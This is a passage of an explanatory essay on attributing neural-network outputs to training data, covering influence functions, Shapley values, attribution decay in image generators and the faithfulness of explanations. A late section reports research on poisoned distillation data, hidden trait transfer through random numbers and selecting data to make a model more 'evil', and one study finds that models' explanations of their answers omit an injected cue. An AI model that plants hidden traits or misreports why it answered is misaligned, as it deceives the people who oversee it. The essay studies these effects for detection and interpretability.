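The exact slopes become less reliable as more data is removed. For the image classifier, the score fell to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this kind of decline to curvature, since a straight line fits a curve only near the point where they touch.

In both tiny models, the slope misses an effect of removing examples. With the duplicated point, slightly changing the weight of either copy doesn't affect the final output, so both slopes are zero. This correctly predicts the effect of removing one copy, but it also predicts no change from removing both, which would lower the output from 1 to 0. With A and B, any positive weight on B eventually leads to an output of 0. The output jumps to ½ only when the weight is exactly zero, and the slope at full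 weight doesn't reflect that jump.

Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the slopes. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition, but people can often modify them to meet it. The high scores are good evidence that jumps like B's are uncommon in the networks tested. They are weaker evidence about duplicates, because removing a random 1% of the examples takes out both members of a given pair only about once in 10,000 tries.

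*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses higher derivatives to go beyond linear approximation. Gunn proves that, under an assumption about the stability of training, the output after removing any given subset of the training data can be predicted with an error as small as desired. The preparation time is proportional to one over the square of the permitted error. So far, the evidence that real training satisfies the assumption comes from a minimal set of experiments with a very small language model.

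### Images that no single source accounts for

Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out effects may reveal little, because the effects themselves can be small. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. They found that the more images a generator had trained on, the less removing any single image changed its output, which they call attribution decay.

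They avoided retraining by building generators from many separate diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. At every step, each generator averages its models' predictions. To remove a training image, they switched off every model trained on it and remade the generated picture from the same random noise.

This works only if switching off those models doesn't remove some other image completely. Dai and Gifford gave each image a code of zeros and ones that marks which models train on it. Each code is different, but all have the same number of ones. With four models and two ones per code, there are six codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the image with code 1100 means switching off the first two models, and each of the other five images was still used to train at least one of the remaining two. The number of codes grows quickly with the number of models.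 An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), mostly used 22 models, each trained on about half the data, which is enough for 705,432 codes.

For each generated picture, they removed each unit of training data in turn and measured the largest change in the picture. A unit could be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. They did this for 25 to 100 pictures from each of 24 generators, which were trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections.

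The average largest change shrank steadily as the training set grew, whether the comparison used pixels or a neural network's measure of what the pictures showed. It shrank even though a larger training set has more units to remove, and so more chances of finding one that matters. The decline also persisted when the data was divided into 96 units at every size, so that each removal took out the same share.

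In a few cases the change was exactly zero. Dai and Gifford trained one generator on handwritten digits in pure black and white, and 14 of the 3,731 images it generated stayed identical after every removal. According to the 2024 paper, they had divided almost 60,000 digits into 190 units, so each removal took out more than 300 training images.

The results for artists point the same way but rest on only two generators, one trained on 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks. For one picture from the smaller generator, the closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data changed the picture significantly. For one picture from the larger generator, the closest training image was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the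 picture largely unchanged. Overall, Dai and Gifford found that removing an artist's works had a clearly smaller effect on the larger generator. But the two generators were trained on different collections, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

### When the most similar image is the wrong cause

People often look for the source of a generated picture by finding the training image most similar to it. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing that image, or its whole unit, and generating the picture again. If the new picture is still closest to the removed image, the resemblance can't be due to that image, because the generator retains no trace of it.

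Sometimes the closest match changes for unrelated reasons. They corrected for this by also removing random units and counting how often the match stayed the same. Suppose the match stays the same in 60 cases out of 100 when the matched image is removed, and in 80 out of 100 when a random one is removed. The false attribution rate is then 60/80, or 75%.

They measured this rate on two series of 62 generators, one for digits and one for pictures of clothing, with 1,024 generated pictures per generator. The rate rose almost without interruption as the training sets grew, and false attributions were common with the largest sets. It rose at different speeds in the two series, so no single rate applies to all image generators.

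This is a problem for explaining a kernel machine's prediction by the training examples most similar to the query. These tests measured similarity between pictures, not gradients, so the rates don't carry over directly to the gradient kernel. But in the case of A and B, the gradient kernel also fails to identify the example whose removal matters.

### From the special generators to ordinary ones

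These generators average dozens of separately trained models, which commercial image generators usually don't do. Averaging may make a generated picture less sensitive to any one training image than it would be in a single network. But removing a training image means switching off about half of the models, which may change the picture for reasons unrelated to that image. We can't tell from the design alone which effect is larger.

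Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with ordinary diffusion models and real retraining. They used sets of 256 and 1,024 images of digits. For each set, they trained one model on all the images and another for each image left out, 1,282 models in all. The largest change from removing an image was again smaller with more data, and they found the same with pictures of clothing. So attribution decay also occurs without the special design, at least for very small datasets of simple images.

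The 2024 paper also compared the two methods using lists of training images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, one list held the eight most similar training images and the other held the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures when Dai and Gifford switched off models, and for 283 when they retrained. Random lists would overlap for about 159. The two methods therefore give similar estimates of how weakly resemblance and influence are related.

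The evidence is much thinner for commercial generators, some of which train on around a billion images. Attribution decay would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested. This is plausible because the trend held across several collections, but nobody has tested it by removing training images. There are also exceptions at any scale. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work that found even commercial models produce near copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million. It is still unknown whether large language models show the same decay, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026).

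### Two assassins

Dai told MIT that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect the output. Defenders of contributions can answer with an old problem about causation. Two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He still dies if we take away one assassin, so by Dai's test neither had any effect, even though he would live if we took away both.

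Dai and Gifford base their test on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation". Lewis held that one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. He didn't hold that every cause must meet this condition, and he set aside cases with two equally good causes because he had no firm opinion about them.

The duplicated training point is an example of this. Each copy pushed the weight up throughout training, so each has a contribution of ½, but leave-one-out retraining gives zero for both. Something similar may happen in large image generators. Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay occurs because the features that matter are spread redundantly across the training set. If so, thousands of paintings may each have helped teach a generator to draw a certain kind of sky, even though it would have learned the same thing without any one of them.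 The fact that no single painting was necessary doesn't imply that none of them had any effect.

I think this defence refutes the claim that an example with no leave-one-out effect did nothing. It doesn't show that contributions identify causes correctly. B had a contribution of zero even though removing B alone changes the output, so redundancy can't explain the zero. The reverse failure occurs with the two identical photos given opposite labels, which had contributions of +0.6 and −0.6 but no joint effect on the weights. The shares of ½ aren't fixed either, and would change if training finished with one copy before starting on the other.

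Interventionists can also handle the assassins case without giving up interventions. Woodward allows tests that hold other factors fixed at values they didn't actually have. If the second assassin doesn't shoot, the first one's shot determines whether the man lives. Likewise, removing one copy of the duplicated point lowers the output from 1 to 0 once the other copy is gone, so the mistake is to test each example only against the full dataset.

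### Removing groups

A simple remedy is to remove redundant examples together. The effect of removing a group can differ greatly from the sum of its members' separate effects, as it does for the two copies. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the effect of retraining without a whole group, such as an artistic style or a class of objects.

The method starts with one ordinary diffusion model trained on all the data. For each group, a short period of additional training makes a copy of the model behave as if it had been trained without that group. The method then compares how probable a generated picture is under the original model and under each copy, using a standard lower bound because the exact probability takes a lot of computation. A group gets a high score if the picture is much less probable under its copy.

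On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the most important group more reliably than similarity or scores for individual images did. The experiments on artistic styles used Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained generator. "Retraining" in those experiments meant fine-tuning again from the same pretrained model, so the generator kept anything it had learned about a style before fine-tuning.

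Measuring the effect of removing a group of examples answers a real what-if question, but someone has to choose the group. A dataset of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs, and far too many larger groups to test. Even natural groups may be too small. Dai and Gifford removed everything by a given artist and often found little change, presumably because other artists had painted similar things. Dai acknowledged in an interview with Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that removing every artwork would leave no model. Attributing an output to the whole training set is therefore always correct, but it explains very little.

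### Shapley values

Another remedy is to test each example against every possible dataset and take an average. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this. Imagine adding the examples to an empty training set one at a time and retraining after each addition. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins, over all the orders in which the examples could arrive:

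φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over all orders [f(x; earlier examples and i) − f(x; earlier examples)]

For the duplicated point, whichever copy arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each copy arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. For A and B, if A arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to ½, and B then brings it back to 0. If B arrives first, neither changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives A a value of ¼ and B a value of −¼.

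| Example | Contribution | Change in output if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy of the duplicated point | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| A | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| B | 0 | +½ | −¼ |

In each order, the changes add up to the difference between the output after training on all the examples and the output before training, so the averages do too. Shapley values are therefore an exact decomposition, like the path-based sums, but they are calculated entirely from the effects of interventions. They credit both copies of the duplicated point and show that B lowers the output.

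Calculating Shapley values directly requires a training run for every subset of the data, and 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs for models in which only some of the training examples can affect a given prediction. A nearest-neighbour model, for instance, uses only the stored examples closest to the query, so one can ignore subsets of the other examples without any error. An ordinary neural network has no examples that can be ignored in this way, because every training example helps to set the shared parameters. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes methods that estimate a kind of Shapley value during a single training run by approximating the effect of each step with a Taylor expansion. These methods avoid retraining, but their estimates are also further from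 the effect that retraining would have.

Even an exact Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any particular removal. Removing B raises the output by ½, not ¼, and removing one of the two copies changes nothing, although each copy has a Shapley value of ½. The average also includes many networks very different from the one whose prediction we want to explain. An example is equally likely to appear anywhere in the order, so with 50,000 training images, a tenth of the weight in each average goes to networks trained on fewer than about 5,000 of them.

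## What training-example sums reveal about the data

Researchers have used sums over training examples, and approximations that need less computation, to study what networks learn from their data, because such a sum needs only one training run. They can compute the gradient kernel itself in small networks but have to use estimates in language models. Some recent studies check these estimates by retraining the model or by unlearning part of its data.

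### Small networks with a computable kernel

Courtois and colleagues first trained a small network on 1,024 points in the plane to distinguish those on a circle of radius 1 from those inside a disc of radius 0.5. The network classified every point correctly, with a boundary close to a circle of radius 0.75. For several new points, they listed the 100 training points with the highest gradient kernel values at the end of training, scaled so that an input's similarity to itself is 1. The lists largely matched the 100 nearest training points in the plane, so the kernel supports a simple account in which this network gives a new point the label of the training points around it.

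Courtois and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly when it used the network's gradients as features. As they acknowledge, this follows from the network's perfect accuracy. The gradient for the last layer's weights is the list of last-layer features, so a linear classifier on the gradients can always copy the network.

In another task, each input was a row of 64 positions with marks at two of them, and the network had to decide whether the middle lay between the marks. After training on 1,024 rows, it classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. The gradient kernel was highest for pairs of rows that shared exactly one mark. This describes the network's features but doesn't explain its answers. For example, a row with marks at 20 and 40, on either side of the middle, shares one mark with a row marked at 20 and 50, which has the same answer,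 and with a row marked at 20 and 25, which has the opposite answer. Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from the similarities alone how the network separated the two classes.

They then trained a larger network to fill in a shape when given its outline. You can do this by moving along each row of pixels, counting how often you cross the outline, and filling in wherever the count is odd. After training on 10,000 images, the network gave answers that overlapped 99.8% with the correct ones (the area they shared, divided by the area that either covered). On a much more intricate shape the overlap was only 51%, so the network hadn't learned this simple counting rule. Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos's view that networks compare new inputs with known examples and have no reason to succeed on inputs far from those examples.

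The support is weak because they couldn't compute the kernel for this network, and they trained it with an optimiser that their version of the theorem doesn't cover. A network that had learned some other rule that works for ordinary outlines would also fail on intricate ones. Gradient descent also finds the counting rule in some cases. Courtois and colleagues designed a network for single rows of pixels, with a structure that suits the rule. They trained a sufficiently wide version on rows with 10 outline pixels, and its error on rows with 20 was about 10⁻⁷. When they enlarged one of the network's filters, training no longer found the rule.

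### Inputs far from the training data

With many familiar kernels, similarity fades with distance, so far from all the stored examples every contribution approaches zero and the prediction returns to the constant b. In a trained network's kernel, similarity can instead grow with distance. The toy husky classifier outputs 0.4 for the husky on snow, (2, −1). For the input (20, −10), which is far outside the range of the training photos, every similarity is ten times larger, and so is the output, which means the classifier's confidence is higher for an input that no real photo could produce than for a real photo.

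In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell and colleagues took the exact path kernel of a small network trained on three clusters of points and used it in a Gaussian process, a method that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. In most directions, as the query moved away from the training data, the kernel values rose and the standard deviation fell. A high kernel value therefore doesn't show that the training data contains good evidence about a query.

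The kernel values weren't proportional to ordinary distance either. Some points near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the last part of training, when the network is already accurate and the few points it still gets wrong keep changing it. They conclude that most contributions to a prediction reflect a broad change in the network's internal representation, built up from a large share of the data. This fits poorly with the idea that a network looks up a few similar cases.

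Guo and colleagues use the gradients to detect inputs that training has not prepared a network for. Suppose the toy classifier had a third input, the amount of blue in the photo, and its value was zero for all four training photos. The gradient for the third weight would be zero on every training photo, so training would never change that weight. If the right answer for a new photo depended on blue, no training photo could contribute to it. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that when a network's training has converged, the remaining error lies mostly in directions that the training gradients barely cover.

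In numerical experiments on simple examples, gaps in the rank of the gradients (the number of independent directions they span) could diagnose failures outside the training distribution. But a model can still be wrong about an input that passes this kind of check. For example, the original toy classifier has two weights and its training photos cover both directions, yet it labels the husky on snow a wolf. Bell observes that existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs already rely implicitly on this kind of decomposition.

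### From the whole path to a few checkpoints

For larger networks, nobody can afford to compute gradients for every example at every step. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi and colleagues introduced a shortcut called TracIn. It uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and scores a training example z for a query x by

score(z, x) = Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(z, w_c) · ∇ℓ(x, w_c)

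Here w_c and η_c are the parameters and step size at checkpoint c. The formula uses each example's loss gradient, which is the output gradient multiplied by the loss slope, so each term is the gradient kernel multiplied by the loss slopes of both examples. A positive score means that training on z at these checkpoints would lower the loss on x.

This saves a great deal of computation, but the scores no longer add up to the output, and they miss whatever happens between checkpoints. The resulting error can be large, as the previous section's model with two training examples, A and B, shows. Suppose training runs for a time of 4, by which point A's exact contribution to the query's output is 0.10. If we apply the same shortcut to the output with two checkpoints, each standing for half of the training, checkpoints at times 0 and 2 give an estimate of 1.85, while checkpoints at times 2 and 4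 give −0.22. The estimates differ because A raises the output early in training and lowers it later, and neither pair of checkpoints captures both effects.

Timing is especially a problem for language models because they often train on a document only once or a few times. A checkpoint score estimates what training on the document would do at that checkpoint, whether or not the model trained on it around then.

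Many studies of language models use only the final parameters. They also compress the gradients, because a model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient of 7 billion numbers for each document. At two bytes per number, the gradients for 5.7 million documents would fill about 80 petabytes. Some methods then scale all gradients to the same length so a few very large ones don't dominate. The resulting scores can rank documents, but they aren't shares of a prediction.

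### Do influential sentences have the relevant property?

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic first applied influence functions to large language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They relied mainly on reading the highest-scoring training text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that the main impression from that study was that surface features drove the scores, with more abstract connections in larger models. They also cite later studies that searched for the documents behind factual answers. In one, supporting documents were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. In two others, ordinary keyword search did better than the influence scores.

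None of these studies had isolated the property they were looking for, so a high score might have come from something else that the document and the query had in common. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that avoids this:

1. Pick a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find all the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one language model on everything and another without those sentences.
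3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Check whether the highest-scoring sentences for these queries have the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each grammatical query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and they ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. For the largest models, the table shows the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property, taking the highest result from three influence methods.

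| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions; words that need a negation | "Which girls ran?"; "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from a corpus of openly licensed text | Paris is the capital of France | Up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | The same | Up to 26% |

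Sentences with the property scored higher on average than other sentences, so the scores do contain relevant information. But more often than not, a high-scoring sentence for a fact didn't state that fact. For reflexive pronouns, keyword search found relevant sentences every time. The comparison with an incorrect sentence also helped a great deal for reflexives and for words that need a negation, but a user who has only a model's answer has no incorrect sentence to compare it with.

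Plain gradient similarity, the closest of the three methods to TracIn, was the weakest. The other two, K-FAC and TrackStar, adjust for the curvature of the loss. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the query. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help because it also links a pronoun to the boy. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high scores to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

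Facts were also hard to remove. Taking out the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removing one fact sometimes even helped with another. For instance, with Warsaw gone from the data, a model could stop confusing it with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

### Testing indirect evidence by retraining

When a sentence without the property scores high, the method may be wrong, or the model may really have learned from that sentence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained five small language models of 67 million parameters each on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it directly and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the models without these 60,000 sentences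 and, for comparison, without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3.

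The influential sentences had grammatical structure in common with the phenomenon, and their influence didn't come from shared vocabulary. Dai and colleagues used a standard keyword score to measure vocabulary overlap with the test sentences. The influential sentences scored only 15% to 33% higher than the random ones, and about half as high as sentences chosen by keyword. Removing the keyword matches also did less damage than removing the influential sentences.

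Of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the whole training set, at most 34% directly contained the phenomenon, and for 14 of the 15 phenomena less than 19% did. An influential example therefore need not resemble the output it influences in the ways a reader would first look for.

Five phenomena had enough direct examples for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples matter less, because they removed only a random sample of them, and the model may have learned the same thing from the rest. The largest losses were generally on phenomena the models hadn't learned well to begin with.

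This is good evidence that influence scores can pick out a group of sentences that matters. It doesn't show that any particular sentence in the group matters, because removing 60,000 together could have a large effect even if many of them had none.

### Pooling documents into regions

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) average scores over groups of documents because they consider the scores of single documents too noisy. They studied OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training data is public. From about 1.26 billion different documents, they sampled 5.7 million and sorted them into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer pages about social life. They then averaged the TrackStar scores of the documents in each bin, usually 10,000. If the errors in the scores are independent, the error in an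 average of 10,000 is a hundred times smaller than the error for a single document. Averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole type of text, such as very short documents.

The comparison covered four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two test knowledge, one of the social sciences and the other of STEM subjects. Documentation was the highest-scoring format for every test except SocialIQA. SocialIQA drew on a wider mix that included customer support, literature and social life, which had positive average scores only for that test. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while scores for the other three correlated much more strongly with one another. The two reasoning tests also differed more from each other than the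 two knowledge tests did.

The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA is, oddly, customer support about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average. Matlin and colleagues cite the low correlations as evidence that the difference doesn't come from a single bin, but this score alone accounts for 16²/576, or 44%, of the total variance among the 576 standardised scores. The same bin scores −7.3 for social-science knowledge, which by itself lowers an ordinary correlation between the two tests by about 0.2. The averages for literature and for customer support also include this bin, so the result for social life, which excludes it, is better evidence that the difference doesn't come from one bin.

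The researchers checked the scores by fine-tuning the model to forget the highest-scoring documents in a topic and comparing the damage with that from forgetting random documents in the same topic. For SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly did more damage. The evidence of greater damage was weak for STEM knowledge, and there was no significant difference for social-science knowledge. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

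This comparison mainly tests whether the scores pick the right documents within a topic. Removing whole regions and retraining would test the map more directly, but would take an enormous amount of computation for a model of this size. The existing study already took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Making the finished model forget documents may also differ from never having trained it on them.

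Claims about groups and regions of data have better support than claims about single examples. Dai and colleagues confirmed theirs by retraining, and Matlin and colleagues found at least one clear effect. Single scores often point to text without the expected property. They also depend on chance because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress, training twice on the same data can yield different models.

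### Influence that changes during training

One problem with single scores is that an example's influence can change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that networks learn in stages, and that the influence of one example on another can rise, fall or change sign from one stage to the next. They studied this first in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and then in language models.

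A training example's influence on a prediction depends on what the network has already learned, so it can change sign during training. This is easy to see when categories form a hierarchy. Suppose a network first learns to tell animals from plants, and later birds from fish. Early on, training on a robin helps it classify a salmon, because both are animals. Later, training on the robin pushes the network towards features of birds, which may make it worse at classifying the salmon.

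A path-based sum includes both stages, but the early positive part and the later negative part can cancel and leave a total near zero, as with example A. A score from the final checkpoint reflects only the last stage, so the robin could appear harmful to the salmon prediction even if the network first learned what an animal is from robins. Examining the contributions stage by stage is a better way to find out where a capability came from.

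The same dependence on the network's state limits the use of influence scores for choosing new training data. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) defends that use but warns that the examples that have most influenced a model so far may not be the best ones to train on next.

### Traits without an obvious source

A model can learn a trait from a dataset even when no document visibly shows it. This can happen in distillation, where a student model trains on a teacher model's responses. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that a student can pick up unwanted traits from its teacher even after filtering removes the documents that obviously display them. Asking a language model to judge each document can work well when a trait is easy to see in the text, but a trait spread thinly over the whole dataset is much harder to detect this way.

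In November 2026, researchers tested ways of tracing a hidden trait on datasets from an earlier project called Phantom Transfer. The project provides poisoned responses from a teacher with the trait and clean responses for comparison, so the researchers knew what there was to find. With one of their methods, GradDiff, they identified the trait without specifying what to look for. Having a clean dataset makes the problem easier than it usually is in practice.

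Long and Paulo (2026) give an even starker case in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, where the training data has no teacher and no meaning. They fine-tuned language models to continue lists of random numbers between 0 and 999, then estimated how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. They could change which animal the model named by training again from the original model and using these estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss.

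The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds or data orders. So the numbers themselves contain nothing about elephants. Their influence comes from how a particular network's parameters happen to link them to its answers, and no one could find it by reading the data. The research is preliminary, and Long and Paulo don't know why the method works.

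Measuring influence on a trait directly, instead of on one response that shows it, can also help. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a method that scores training data by its effect on a direction inside the network that represents a concept, such as "evil". In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method separated harmful from harmless training examples more cleanly than standard influence functions did. According to FAR.AI's account of the paper, fine-tuning on the 10% to 20% of examples that several of the methods scored highest could make a model significantly more "evil" than fine-tuning on the full dataset. This result again supports a claim about a group of examples.

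Selecting data to strengthen a trait seems easier than removing data to get rid of one. Rosser and Lee used many attribution methods to try to filter out the fine-tuning data behind unwanted habits in OLMo models, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Retraining on the filtered data had little effect on most of these habits.

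The scores may have missed the relevant examples, the remaining examples may have been enough to teach the same habits, or the model may have already acquired the habits in pretraining. In the last case, they would come from the starting output b, which a sum over the fine-tuning examples does not explain.

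## Faithfulness: what an explanation must be true to

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give the judge.

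A useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on how well people perform when using it.

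A language model's explanation of its own answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence naming a wrong option as an expert's choice. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it. For three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

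Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree. An explanation is normally a simplification, so it loses information and must go wrong on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. An exact sum over training examples seems to be an exception because it reproduces the network's output, though that is only one kind of faithfulness.

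### Outputs, steps and weights

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the steps the model carries out. To check explanatory faithfulness, they compare the explanation's intermediate values with the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

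The network with two ReLU units from earlier, f = ReLU(s + p) − ½ ReLU(−p), illustrates the difference. For the husky on snow, the snow score s is 2 and the face score p is −1, so both units output 1 and the network outputs 0.5. The formula s + 1.5p also gives 0.5, so it is behaviourally faithful for this photo, but it does not compute either unit's output. An explanatorily faithful account would add the two scores to get 1, find that the face score is 1 below zero, and subtract half of that from the sum.

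In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction and emphasise that explanatory faithfulness can be approximate and depends on the choice of data. They also doubt that layers are the right steps to match, because networks with different numbers of layers can carry out the same computation. They instead require an explanation to describe each part it covers in enough detail for someone to rebuild what that part does, within a chosen margin of error. Describing every part as "a mathematical function" would be true but too vague to meet this requirement.

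Researchers who decompose a network's weights use "faithful" differently. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) calls a set of components faithful if they add up to the network's weights. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, but it is easy to satisfy on its own. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the method, said on Filan's podcast (*Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that a single component equal to the whole network would add up correctly but do very little to break the network into simpler parts. The method therefore also favours simple components and using as few of them as possible for any one input.

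*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) calls the requirement that the components sum to the network's parameters parameter-faithfulness, and adds a separate requirement, mechanistic faithfulness. For each input, the method labels some components as important. Switching off any combination of the others, fully or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. Switching them all off together isn't a strict enough test, because two components might have opposite effects that cancel.

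### Where the exact sum is faithful

The exact path kernel has perfect behavioural faithfulness because its sum equals the trained network's output on every input. It is also faithful to the recorded training run, because each contribution to the sum is the total effect of one training example's gradients on the output during that run.

The corresponding sum for the weights is perfectly parameter-faithful. After one step, the toy classifier's weights are (0.4, 0.4), which is the sum of (0.2, 0.1) from wolf A, (0.2, 0) from wolf B, (0, 0.1) from husky C and (0, 0.2) from husky D. To find out which of these components the classifier needs for the photo of the husky on snow, we can switch some of them off. If we switch off wolf A and both huskies, the output stays at 0.4, which suggests that only wolf B matters. But the output falls to 0.1 if we switch off only wolf A, and rises to 0.7 if we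 switch off only the two huskies. The three components appeared not to matter because their effects cancel. By Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, all four components are important, so the decomposition doesn't separate the components the classifier uses on this photo from those it could do without.

The exact sum isn't explanatorily faithful. A network classifies a photo by multiplying and adding numbers layer by layer. It doesn't load the training photos, compute gradients or compare the new photo with old ones. The sum's intermediate values correspond to stages of training, not to values in hidden layers. Adding the contributions from the first 500 training steps to the starting output gives the output the network would have produced at that point in training.

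Another example is the pair of photos with identical numbers and opposite labels that we added to the toy training set earlier. Adding them didn't change the classifier's weights after one training step, but it added contributions of +0.6 and −0.6 to the table. The classifiers trained with and without the pair are therefore identical but have different tables, so at least one table must contain something irrelevant to how the classifier works. Both tables can still be correct accounts of training, because the two classifiers were trained on different data.

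### Why matching outputs is weak evidence

Courtois and colleagues' task with two marks in a row of 64 positions has only 2,016 possible inputs, so someone could write down the network's answer to each one. This lookup table would match the network on every input but would not show how the network finds its answers. Any other network that solved the task would have the same table, whatever method it used.

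Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without endorsing it. The lookup table is a counterexample, because it makes the same predictions as the network without doing any of the network's reasoning.

Disagreement is much more informative, because an explanation that predicts different outputs from the model's must have missed something or added something false. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat accurate outputs as necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, but their own results show why accurate outputs are not sufficient. They decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. With all the components they had found switched on, its prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. They then ran an optimiser that searched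 for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant components. The KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps and about 25 after 160. They don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such attack, but the near-perfect loss did not reveal the problem.

### Tests that an explanation can fail

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two simple tests and applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels. If a map hardly changes, it isn't much use for understanding what the network learned.

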